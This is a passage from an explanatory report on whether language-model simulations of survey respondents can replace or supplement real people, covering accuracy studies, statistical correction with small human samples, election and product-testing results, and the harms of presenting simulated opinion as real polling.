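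For the fourth experiment, Verasight built the most elaborate simulation it could. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) took 1,000 profiles from census records and used about 15,000 earlier interviews to estimate each profile's party, ideology, past vote, view of the economy and news habits. GPT-5.4 then gave probabilities for the answers to 16 questions. Because the attitudes are estimates rather than one person's own answers, the profiles are not digital twins in the strict sense, despite the report's title.

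| Estimate | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
| All 16 questions | 6.6 |
| Federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The simulation was nearly as accurate as a real poll of 1,000 people on the two questions that pollsters ask constantly. It did badly on recent events and on subjects where party loyalty does not determine people's opinions. Simulating 5,000 people instead of 500 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, since a larger simulated sample repeats the model's errors.

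Errors for individual groups were larger than the overall error. They ranged from 7.6 to 9.6 points across education levels, and were 10.4 points for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. Overestimates for one group and underestimates for another had partly cancelled out in the national figures.

Pew found exaggerated differences between the parties, but Verasight's simulated Democrats and Republicans were too evenly split, possibly because of how the company built the profiles. It used separate statistical models to estimate party, ideology and past vote from demographics, so a profile could combine a Republican label with a Democratic vote more often than real people do. This could lead GPT-5.4 to place that person near the middle. Morris and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that the estimated attitudes missed the real national figures by about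 3.6 points before the language model answered any questions.

Real people's answers still made up most of the cost. The 15,000 interviews would cost about $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's own panel.

Election results provide a check that does not depend on Verasight's polls. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, simulated survey data had a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties across 14 races. Polling averages from the same day had an error of 6.4 points. Voting is one of the easier subjects for these models, so the result is a poor sign for less familiar questions.

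### Which estimates can researchers trust?

Skipped answers are the safest to estimate, provided the system has learned from other people's answers to the same question. Estimates for a missing year are good enough to study broad trends, but about a quarter of Kim and Lee's were off by more than 5 points, so they can't reliably detect a shift of 2 or 3 points. Neither Kim and Lee's results nor the later twin studies justify using a model alone to measure opinion on a new question.

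The type of task affects accuracy more than the type of person. In Kim and Lee's test, the AUC was 0.161 lower for predicting answers to a new question than for filling in a missing year, a difference almost six times the gap between the most and least educated people. It would therefore be a mistake to trust an estimate on a new question just because it concerns white graduates, or to reject every estimate of a skipped answer just because it concerns someone without a high school education. There is less reason to trust prompted twins for any group, especially Black adults and Republicans.

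A researcher with a new question can also put it to some of the respondents. The model then only has to fill in the missing answers for the rest, which is much easier than predicting answers to a question no one has answered. The researcher can use the real answers to measure and correct the model's errors.

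## Can a small human sample correct the simulated results?

A researcher can use a small sample of real answers to estimate how far a model's answers are off, then remove that error from the simulated result. This method is called rectification. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proved that it gives valid estimates however biased the model is. For a simple average, it is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used.

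1. Collect *N* profiles that represent the population, and have the model answer for each one.
2. Draw a random sample of *n* people from the same population and ask them the question.
3. Have the model answer for these *n* people too.
4. Subtract the model's answer from each person's real answer, average the differences, and add the result to the simulated average from step 1.

$$\text{corrected estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - m_i)$$

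Here *m* is the model's probability that a person says yes, and *h* is the person's real answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Suppose a model predicts that 10,000 profiles have an average probability of 0.62 of saying yes. In a sample of 400 real people, half (0.50) say yes, but the model's average prediction for them is 0.61. The model overestimates this sample by 11 points, so the corrected estimate for the population is 0.62 + (0.50 − 0.61) = 0.51. This is one point above the human average because the model rates the 400 people as slightly less likely to say yes than the 10,000 profiles.

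### How many people is the model worth?

The 400 people already provide an estimate of 0.50 without any help, so the model is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise. The variance of the corrected estimate is about

$$\frac{\text{Var}(m)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(h-m)}{n}$$

The first term is tiny when there are thousands of simulated cases. The second depends on how much the model's error varies from person to person. The correction removes a constant error, so it does no harm if the model is 11 points too high for everybody. Getting the total right is no help if the model cannot predict who will say yes.

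Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for the human answers and 0.2 for the model's, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The variance of the differences is then 0.25 + 0.04 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the human answers. The margin of error falls from 4.9 points to 4.3. A researcher without a model would need about 520 people, the effective sample size, to get an equally precise estimate.

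If the correlation is 0, the variance of the differences rises to 0.29, and the corrected estimate using 400 people is only as precise as one based on about 343 people's answers alone. In this example, the model helps only if the correlation is above about 0.2, slightly higher than the average for Peng and colleagues' digital twins.

*PPI++* (2023) reduces this risk by giving the model an adjustable weight, λ:

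$$\text{human average} + \lambda\,(\text{model average over } N - \text{model average over } n)$$

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the human answers. With the best weight and a very large *N*, the effective sample size is about *n*/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the human and simulated answers. A correlation of 0.5 increases the effective sample size by a third, but a correlation of 0.2 increases it by only 4 percent. Most models predict individuals poorly, so we expect small gains.

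The researcher has to estimate the best weight from the same few people, which adds error. *PPI++* claims that its intervals always improve on those from human answers alone, but *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this holds only for large samples. For normally distributed data, the correlation has to exceed 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.05 for 400 people and 0.16 for 40. Survey answers are rarely normally distributed, so these thresholds are a rough guide. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same people to choose the weight and to calculate the margin of error tends to make the margin too small.

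### Who has to be in the two samples?

The *n* people and the *N* profiles must represent the same population. If a model generates the profiles and makes too many of them professionals, the simulated average describes a population with too many professionals. The correction does not remove this error, because it comes from a sample with the right proportion of professionals.

Researchers can avoid the problem by taking the profiles from census data. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) supplements the General Social Survey with about 3.4 million records from the American Community Survey, a government survey, and weights both to match the adult population. However, a profile can include only facts that both surveys record, such as income, education and occupation, but not political views.

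Rectification also assumes that the people who respond are like those who do not. Suppose half of a population struggles to pay its bills, but these people respond less often, so they make up only 40 percent of the human sample. The corrected estimate will then be close to 40 percent. Weighting can solve this if response rates differ because of facts in the profile, such as age or education. It can't if, among people with the same profile, those in financial trouble are less likely to respond. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) simulated surveys in which whether people responded depended on what their answer would be. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value at most 0.2 percent of the time.

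### Small groups

Correcting the results for one group requires real people from that group. Suppose the sample includes 40 people who did not finish high school, and the researcher simulates 1,000 more. With the same standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error is about 14 points, compared with 15.5 for the 40 people alone. Simulating 100,000 people instead of 1,000 would hardly reduce the margin, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 40 real ones. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 310 real people from the group, compared with 384 without a model.

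Comparing two groups is even harder, because with 40 real people in each, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 19 points. Women and men usually differ by only a few points, so a correction based on samples this small could not show which group agrees more.

Bang and colleagues propose another way to use a small sample, counting the model's estimate as if it came from extra respondents. Suppose 50 percent of 40 real people say yes, and a model worth 27 respondents estimates 65 percent. The combined estimate is (40 × 50 + 27 × 65)/67, or 56 percent. On average over many questions, such combined estimates are as accurate as those from a sample of 67 people.

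The model estimates a group's answers much more accurately when the prompt includes the real result for the whole population. In a test with 246 poll questions and twenty demographic and political groups, Claude Fable 5.2 alone was as accurate as a sample of 27 people from the group, and including the overall result raised that to 163. Adding 25 real people from the group raised it to 186. Much of the improvement came from simple arithmetic, since adding the model's predicted difference between the group and the whole population to the real overall result was already as accurate as a sample of 116 people.

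For women and men, however, using the overall result as the estimate for both was as accurate as surveying 179 people, compared with 34 for the best model without real results. Pooling also leaves part of the model's error in the estimate, whereas rectification removes it on average. Pooling suits a survey with many questions, where the average error matters more than a few bad estimates, but it is riskier when a decision depends on one group's answer to one question.

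### One correction for two different errors

Suppose 40 percent of graduates and 60 percent of an equally large group of non-graduates support a policy, and a model estimates 50 percent for both. Its overall figure is correct, so the correction is zero, and the estimates stay 10 points too high for graduates and 10 points too low for non-graduates.

An overall correction can also make one group's estimate worse. If a model's estimate is 4 points too high for women and 14 points too high for men, the correction subtracts 9 points from both. The estimate for men improves, but the one for women goes from 4 points too high to 5 points too low.

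In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they simulated how many calories Americans eat in a day. One overall correction reduced the error for men from 13.9 to 8.7 percent but raised it for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. It reduced the error for both reported income groups, from 8.3 to 4.3 percent for households earning $35,000 to $44,999 and from 8.3 to 5.5 percent for those earning $100,000 or more.

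### Gains in real surveys

Krsteski and colleagues tested rectification on the calorie question and two Pew questions. One Pew question asked people to compare their standard of living with their parents' at the same age, and the other asked how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of major decisions. The researchers simulated answers with four small or older models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and corrected the results using answers from 100 real people. The table shows errors as a percentage of the true average, and the range of gains across the three questions.

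| Source of the simulated answers | Average error, uncorrected | Average error, corrected | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 55.6% | 4.3% | 2.6% to 6.1% |
| Profile and persona based on earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 1.0% to 14.2% |
| Fine-tuning on earlier rounds of the survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | 1.0% to 2.8% |
| Fine-tuning on group results from other Pew questions | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.3% to 1.9% |

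Most of the large drop in error came from the 100 people. The best weight on the models averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, and adding hundreds or thousands of simulated answers typically helped about as much as interviewing a few more people (last column). Giving the models their full weight was worse than leaving them out. It made the sample of 100 people only as useful as a sample of 27 to 86, depending on the method and the question.

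Larger studies found similar gains. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) combined human and simulated answers in the same way. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects*, they added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275.

Wei and Zhu tested 37 opinion questions and 46 health questions. The best language-model predictions increased the effective sample size by 2.8 percent for opinions, equivalent to adding about 100 people to a survey of 3,544, and by 2.6 percent for health. Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier surveys increased it more, by 7.5 percent for opinions and 12.2 percent for health. The gains were usually smaller for estimates of how answers differ by sex, education, age and race, so rectification usually helps less with the comparisons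 that matter most for studying class and gender.

Language models may still be useful when a question is too new for a statistical model to have learned from earlier answers. GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rated their own health correlated at 0.44 with the real answers. A statistical model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people and 0.46 after training on 1,000.

These studies used models well behind the current ones. A better model could increase the gains, but the profiles still limit how well it can predict individuals.

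A model can also help a researcher decide how many people to ask each question. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) found that the best weight on the model's predictions was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one dataset and 40 of 133 in another. They therefore assigned more people to questions that the model predicts badly, in proportion to the square root of the variance that remains after the correction. A question with four times the remaining variance gets twice as many people.

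Rectification alone reduced the average squared error by 3.6 percent in the first dataset and 1.5 percent in the second. Reassigning people as well raised the reductions to 11.4 and 10.5 percent. To plan the reassignment before a survey begins, the researcher must predict which new questions will be difficult, which requires an archive of older questions with both human and simulated answers.

### Should human answers go to training or correction?

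A researcher with 1,000 human answers could use them to fine-tune the model or to correct its results (rectification). Krsteski and colleagues tried several ways of dividing the answers between the two on the calorie question. The error was lowest when 200 answers went to fine-tuning and 800 to rectification. It averaged 1.2 percent when fine-tuning received at most 200 answers and 3.0 percent when it received at least 600. More fine-tuning increased the gain in effective sample size, but only from 0.3 to 1.2 percent. The best split may differ for other questions, since this result comes from only one.

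The human answers used to fine-tune a model can't also be used to correct its results. The model may memorise those answers, so it appears to make no errors on the people who gave them, and the correction comes out near zero. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing training data also makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 74 South Koreans' ratings of claims about COVID-19, on a scale from 1 ("not accurate at all") to 4 ("very accurate"). The model's ratings of false claims averaged 1.57, while those of other real people averaged 2.04. A correction based on the same 74 people raised the model's average only to 1.58.

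### Averages, relationships and individuals

Rectification corrects an average but leaves the individual answers unchanged. Choi and colleagues therefore used a wider set of tests to compare it with prompting and fine-tuning. Their May 2020 survey covered 18 true and 18 false claims. Each person's score was their average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones, so a high score meant the person could tell them apart. Seventy-four people served as the small human sample, and the researchers tested every method on 1,392 others.

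| Method | Distance from the real distribution of scores | Match with real relationships | Correlation with individuals' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, all claims at once | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Prompt with five real people's answers, all claims at once | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Prompt with five real people's answers, one claim at a time | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
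| Fine-tuned, model writes its answer | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned, added layer picks an option | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.37 |

A lower distance is better. The second column compares how scores relate to twelve characteristics, such as age, income and trust in intuition, where 1 is a perfect match.

Fine-tuning produced both the best results and some of the worst, depending on how the model gave its answer. The best fine-tuned version was clearly ahead only on the distribution of scores. On relationships and individuals, its small lead over prompting with one claim at a time could be due to chance, and that prompt needed no human answers. Even at the best correlation, 0.37, the simulation explained only about 14 percent of the differences between people's scores. Choi and colleagues ran each method once on one survey, so the ranking is tentative.

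Rectification is missing from the table because it produces only averages, and it didn't always make those more accurate. For the least accurate prompt, it moved the average rating of false claims from 1.77 to 2.12, closer to the real average of 2.04. For another prompt, it moved the average from 2.02 to 2.11, further from the real one. The corrected averages for all four prompts were between 2.11 and 2.12, which suggests that they mostly reflected the 74 people's ratings.

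The best fine-tuned model reproduced real relationships somewhat better for men (0.89) than for women (0.77), but the confidence intervals overlapped. Its correlation with individuals' scores was nearly the same for men (0.38) and women (0.36). It reproduced relationships much less well among conservatives (0.40), but there were only 215 of them, so the confidence interval was wide (0 to 0.65). Choi and colleagues did not test rectification separately for women and men.

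### Training on the answers of groups

Suh and colleagues fine-tune a model on the share of each group that chose each option. This has two advantages over training on individuals' answers. The model learns how divided a group is as well as its most common answer, and the researcher needs only published results. Unlike rectification, this method can also produce estimates for questions nobody has asked, although accuracy can fall sharply on such questions, as it did for Kim and Lee's fine-tuned model.

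Suh and colleagues found that the training reduced errors on a survey the model had not seen. Krsteski and colleagues used the same training data with three models and got much less consistent results. The table shows the uncorrected error before and after training.

| Model | Calories, before | Calories, after | Living standards, before | Living standards, after | Supreme Court, before | Supreme Court, after |
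|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 214% | 166% | 83% | 56% | 12% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 108% | 360% | 61% | 50% | 45% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 18% | 14% | 29% | 37% | 37% |

Training clearly helped in three of the nine cases. The calorie question was especially hard because the models had to list everything a person ate in a day, while the training data contained only multiple-choice questions. But training helped in only two of the six cases for the other two questions, which were multiple-choice and came from the same Pew panel as the training data.

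The Pew data cover 22 American groups, so a model trained on them learns how, for example, American graduates differ from other Americans. But graduates in other countries may differ from their compatriots in other ways. Cao and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on national results from the World Values Survey and Pew. Choi and colleagues report that this training generalised to questions and countries left out of it. Even if training improves the results for a new country, large errors can remain, and measuring them requires a random sample of people who live there.

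## What happens to decisions based on simulated people?

Companies, campaigns and policy organisations already use simulated people. Their own accounts are the best evidence of how they have used these simulations, because most other success stories come from firms that sell them.

### Who uses simulated people?

Heartland Forward's *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026) brought simulated people into a policy debate. It reports that 75.7 percent support expanding Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, to cover care after childbirth, and that 79.2 percent support paid maternity leave from employers. The start-up Aaru produced these answers by simulating thousands of people from demographic and behavioural data rather than asking real people.

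Political strategists and pollsters have also experimented with simulated people. Marginal Revolution's *Using AI in politics* (2023) quotes a British campaign strategist who had run "simple experiments" with simulated focus groups and polls, including interviews with simulated swing voters. During the 2024 British election, the polling company Ipsos showed campaign material to AI personas. According to Ipsos' *Marginal Moments*, statements from local candidates led four in five personas to prefer a candidate from a different party, which would be an enormous effect among real voters. Ipsos recommends the personas mainly for early creative work. Gallup sees simulated answers as useful for testing questionnaires and promises never to present them as human answers.

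The evidence from business is less direct. *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Aaru's work with Spindrift, a maker of sparkling water, led to the launch of a still tea. Simulated consumers seem to have influenced a real product, but the article doesn't report how well the tea sold.

Aaru's co-founder Ned Koh also told Roytburg about a survey in which 82 percent of people said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Aaru's simulation put the figure at about 40 percent, and Koh says the true rate is 20 to 30 percent. The example is a good reason for companies not to treat survey answers as the truth about what people will do. But Koh chose this question from a whole survey, so it can't show how accurate the simulation's other answers were.

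Some sales claims include no comparison with real people. DataDiggers' *Simulating Policy Reaction Using Correlix Models* describes an unnamed agency that revised a policy after a simulation, "improving predicted acceptance by 18%". The prediction came from the simulation, so the figure is not evidence that real people preferred the new draft.

Civil servants sometimes simulate their superiors instead of the public. The Spectator Australia reports that officials in several British departments have signed up for software that imitates politicians, to find out how ministers might react to a proposal.

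### Choosing which group to target

Suppose a party wants to send a message about self-reliance to the people most likely to agree with it. The party simulates voters at each level of education, targets the level that agrees most, and uses the size of the gap to decide how much of its budget to spend there.

Chen and colleagues made this kind of decision twice, once from simulated answers and once from real ones. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's single answers, the median gap was 2.3 times as wide as the real one on the American questions and 2.5 times as wide on the international ones. The simulated answers led to the wrong group being chosen in 50 percent of American cases and 72 percent of international ones.

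The simulations also produced gaps between groups that were nearly alike in reality. Chen and colleagues counted a gap as false if it was at least 25 points wide in the simulation and no more than 10 points wide in reality. False gaps appeared in 28 percent of the international cases for Sonnet 4.6, and in up to 41 percent for the other models.

The most extreme class example resembles the party's problem. When Sonnet simulated answers on whether people should provide for themselves, education levels differed by 74 points (95 percent confidence interval: 60 to 86), but the real difference was under 5. A party that trusted the simulation would concentrate its message on one education level, although people at every level were about equally likely to agree with the message.

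How serious a given rate of wrong choices is depends on the number of groups and how much they differ. Choosing at random between women and men would be wrong half of the time, and choosing at random among seven political groups would be wrong 86 percent of the time. An error rate of 50 percent is therefore no better than chance for gender, but much better than chance for political groups. A wrong choice also matters little when the groups are similar. If 41 percent of one group agrees and 40 percent of another does, the party loses only one percentage point of agreement by targeting the second.

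Some of the wrong choices must also come from small samples, because Chen and colleagues simulated only about 100 people per question. If 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of another agree, even a perfect simulation of fifteen people from each group would produce a tie or the wrong order about a third of the time. Simulating thousands of people would remove this noise, but not the model's errors.

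A simulation can also hide a group that a campaign should target. Wang, Shan and Ku found that models shrank or reversed many real differences in attitudes. A party that relied on the models' answers might send everyone the same message when it needed several.

### Simulated voters in the 2026 Senate elections

Elections are an unusually clear test because a model can't have learned the result in advance. Verasight simulated 14 competitive Senate races in 2026, drawing 1,000 personas per state from a population table adjusted to match the 2024 election result and current party loyalties. GPT-6 Sol estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. Verasight fixed its forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

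| Measure | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The stronger Republican lean accounts for about two thirds of the simulation's extra squared error. Without either lean, the typical errors would have been 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. But a campaign could not have made this correction before the election, because it requires knowing the result. Fourteen races are too few to rule out luck. Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, also used preliminary results.

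The simulation usually got the direction of group differences right. Its estimates for groups correlated at 0.79 with those of the CNN Voter Poll, but the gaps between groups were too small. Chen and colleagues mostly found gaps that were too wide, so a campaign can't correct its simulations by shrinking every gap.

Verasight's largest errors were for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. These groups include many of the people a campaign hopes to persuade or bring to the polls. A simulation that is accurate mainly for loyal partisans does little to help a campaign decide whom to contact, because the campaign can already guess how those partisans will vote.

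Errors on policy questions can mislead decisions more directly. Morris and colleagues describe an earlier Verasight test that asked whether to limit local zoning rules so builders could put up more homes, or to leave the rules alone. The simulation put the wrong side in the lead, so a politician who relied on it to follow public opinion would have chosen the less popular policy. It also overstated support for both options, because almost no simulated person answered "don't know". In the same test, estimates for Black and Hispanic respondents were off by about 15 points on average.

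Such mistakes are hard to notice because the answers sound reasonable. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion piece for campaign professionals, argues that plainly ridiculous results would cause few problems. It cites an older test against the American National Election Studies, in which 48 percent of the relationships estimated from simulated answers differed significantly from the human ones, and nearly a third of those that differed pointed in the opposite direction. A strategist who used such results to identify the voters a candidate appeals to could court people inclined to vote against the candidate.

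### When can a campaign risk a wrong answer?

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for simulated focus groups. A party may hold a focus group to learn how voters make sense of an issue together, or to compare messages it has already written. The researchers rule out simulation for the first purpose, whatever the stakes. Simulated participants tend to be too agreeable, drift from their assigned views and leave out minority opinions, so their conversation can't reveal how real people argue and change their minds.

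For comparing messages, the minimum standard rises with the cost of a mistake.

| How the party will use the result | Minimum standard |
|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | A persona prompt, with or without data about real voters |
| Limited, reversible decisions, such as scheduling | Personas based on real data, with a check by real people where possible |
| Paid advertising or targeting | A simulation calibrated with real people, then human groups or experiments before the party acts |

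In the researchers' example, a party uses simulation only to shorten its list of messages for swing voters. It simulates reactions to three messages, finds that one arouses little interest, and tests the leading message in live groups before investing in it. In an interview with Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Novelli says that some decisions, such as entering an alliance with another party, should never rest on a simulated focus group.

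These rules are inferred from known weaknesses, and the example is invented, so the rules still need testing in real campaigns. But Chen and colleagues' results support putting targeting in the strictest category.

Cheap simulations also make it easier to look for a convenient answer. Novelli and colleagues worry that rival factions in a party could keep commissioning simulations until they get the result they want. They may not have to try many times, because the answers can depend on the order of the options. When Chen and colleagues reversed that order, about 10 percent of Sonnet 4.6's answers to the American questions changed, compared with 1 percent when they repeated the same prompt.

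### Ranking new products

The best results come from consumer research. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal et al., 2025) tested simulated consumers on 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products. The researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive or the consultancy PyMC Labs. In the original surveys, 9,300 Americans each rated how likely they were to buy one proposed product, from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then answered as those people, based on their demographics.

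When the researchers asked for a number from 1 to 5, the models nearly always answered 3, while most people had chosen 4 or 5. The researchers therefore had the models answer in a sentence or two. A second program, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, compared each reply with five reference sentences, one for each rating. The more closely the reply resembled a reference sentence, the more probability the program gave that rating. With this method, the similarity between the spread of GPT-4o's ratings and that of the human ratings rose from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

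The study's headline figure is 90 percent, and it measures how well the simulation ranked the products. The researchers split the human participants in each survey into two halves and calculated how closely the products' average ratings in one half correlated with those in the other. They then compared the simulation with a human half in the same way:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correlation between simulated and human averages}}{\text{correlation between two human halves}}$$

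For example, if the two human halves correlate at 0.70 and the simulation correlates with a human half at 0.63, the score is 0.63/0.70, or 90 percent. The score does not mean that 90 percent of simulated consumers gave the right rating, and the study did not compare the ratings with sales.

A score of 100 percent means that the simulation ranks products as well as another sample of 75 to 200 people does. Such a sample has errors of its own, so a simulation that gave the true average for every product could score above 100 percent.

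Even so, the models' answers contained useful information about the products. GPT-4o scored 88 percent, while a standard statistical method trained on half of the surveys scored only 65 percent in the same comparison. The main reason for caution is that the researchers had adjusted the reference sentences by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the language-model method might do worse on new ones.

The results for age and income were encouraging. Younger and older real people were less willing to buy than middle-aged ones. GPT-4o reproduced both differences, while Gemini reproduced only the one for younger people. Participants had described their income by choosing one of six statements, four of which suggested money problems. Real people who chose one of those four were less willing to buy, and so were their simulated counterparts. GPT-4o exaggerated the effect of one statement, perhaps because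 the statement described the person's finances as "in danger".

This comparison averages over all the products, so it shows that simulated people with money problems were more reluctant to buy, but not whether the models could predict which products poorer people preferred. The models reproduced differences by gender and region less well, though neither had much effect on real people's ratings. Only nine surveys recorded ethnicity, and the models did not reproduce its effects consistently. Maier and colleagues advise caution with any result for a subgroup.

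Demographics still mattered for the overall ranking. Without them, Gemini's ratings had a very realistic spread, but its score for ranking the products fell from 92 to 50 percent. A company that checked only the spread would have chosen the worse simulation.

Maier and colleagues suggest screening many ideas with simulated consumers and testing only the most promising ones on people. Suppose a company has twenty ideas and keeps the five with the highest simulated ratings. If simulated ratings and true appeal correlate at 0.7, the best idea is among those five roughly four times out of five, compared with one time in four if the company chooses at random. The company saves the cost of fifteen human surveys, and people will probably reject any bad idea among the five.

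When a simulation screens ideas before a human panel sees them, the panel never evaluates the good ideas that the simulation rejects. If the model wrongly predicts what poorer people want, it may eliminate a product designed for them before any of them has seen it. Random errors therefore do less harm in early screening than errors about a particular group. One remedy is to send the panel a few of the rejected ideas as well, which would show how often the simulation discards something people like.

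### Testing AI assistants on simulated customers

Developers use simulated people to decide whether an AI assistant is good enough. In τ-Bench, a widely used test, one model acts as a shop's customer service assistant and another plays a customer who wants to change or return an order. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers with real people from four countries, with about 40 in most groups. GPT-4o was the assistant throughout.

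The researchers picked 18 tasks, three from each of six levels of difficulty. At these levels, the assistant had succeeded with simulated customers 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the time, so its average with them was 50 percent. The table shows the results with people aged 18 to 34. The last column gives the absolute difference between the simulated and human success rates at each level, averaged over the six levels.

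| Customers aged 18 to 34 | Assistant's success rate | Average difference from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| White Americans, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| Black Americans, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Across all ages, the assistant succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with the white American group and 39.4 percent with the Black American group. The average success rate with simulated customers was almost exactly right for the first group and about 11 points too high for the second. A developer who tested the assistant only on simulated customers would not have discovered that it served Black customers worse.

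The gap remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. It was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1 and 33.4 percent), but only 22 Black participants were in that age group. The differences between countries could be due to chance. The researchers selected the American groups by race and dialect together, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

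The last column probably overstates the simulation's errors. The researchers sorted the tasks using just five simulated runs, and a task that failed five times might well succeed on the sixth, even with the same simulated customer. But this affects every group in the same way, so it does not explain the gap between the two American groups.

A developer can also get a better result by changing the simulated customer. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same assistant succeeded 67.0 percent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. All of these models are well behind current ones, so the exact figures may not apply to assistants on sale now.

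### People who are spoken for but not asked

The clearest documented harm is to readers of the American news site Axios, who were misinformed. *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say* (Tangermann) describes how Axios reported Aaru's maternal health figures as the views of American adults, and later added a note that Aaru is a simulation company. The article told readers that 88 percent of Americans considered maternal mortality a serious problem, and 50+1 (2026), a site that averages polls, observes that it had looked like a report on any other poll. The assistant's lower success rate with Black customers is also documented, but in an experiment rather than in a real shop.

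Simulating people's opinions can wrong them even if the figures are accurate. Suppose 75.7 percent of Americans do support expanding Medicaid after childbirth. The new mothers who depend on it still had no opportunity to say what they need or mention a problem nobody had thought to ask about. An ordinary poll also leaves most people out, but random sampling gives each of them a chance to be heard. 50+1 considers this equal chance part of the purpose of polling and excludes simulated results from its averages. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* makes a similar argument about policy, where legitimacy often depends on hearing from the people a decision affects most.

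Other harms are only predictions so far. The most important for poorer people and minorities is that simulations will crowd out research with real people. Novelli and colleagues explain how this could happen without anyone intending it. A simulation takes hours and human focus groups take weeks, so a strategist in a hurry chooses the simulation. After several campaigns, the party's staff are out of practice at interpreting real conversations and can't quickly regain the skill in a crisis. eWEEK predicts that tight budgets will push governments toward simulations too.

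People who are hard to reach would probably lose the most. They are expensive to recruit, so replacing them saves the most money, but Novelli and colleagues point out that the data for simulating them are often poor. Ratto also found that models were less accurate for poorer people and minorities, which is hard to reconcile with some vendors' claims that simulation would help people who are hard to reach. The PSC, a British consultancy, says that simulated users can help consultations give "fair weight to quieter or emerging voices".

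Simulated opinion could also start to influence real opinion. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that she fears politicians will ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) warns more generally that AI can make it hard to tell measuring opinion from manufacturing it. If later simulations learn from polls that contain simulated answers, errors could compound. None of these sources documents a case of this happening.

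Novelli and colleagues accept that a political party that has never been able to afford focus groups may gain something from simulated ones, because it is not giving up any human research. The same could be true of a small charity or a local council. But an organisation that has no answers from real people to compare with the simulated ones cannot find out which groups its simulation gets wrong.

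## What should be checked before simulated people inform a decision?

Checking whether a simulation is accurate requires real people's answers, but organisations usually turn to simulation when nobody has asked people their question. They can test the simulation on similar questions that people have already answered, and rely on it for the new question only to the extent that it matched those answers.

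### Two published checklists

Chen and colleagues recommend seven checks for anyone who uses simulated respondents:

1. Report accuracy for individuals and for the whole population separately.
2. Compare individual accuracy with simple predictions from real data, and give credit for near misses on ordered scales.
3. Report how strongly group membership determines the answers, as well as each group's average.
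4. Before acting on a difference between groups, measure how often the model widens gaps, picks the wrong group or invents a difference.
5. Report how many replies were unusable.
6. Don't assume that a larger model is safer.
7. Claim accuracy only for the population, subject and level of detail tested.

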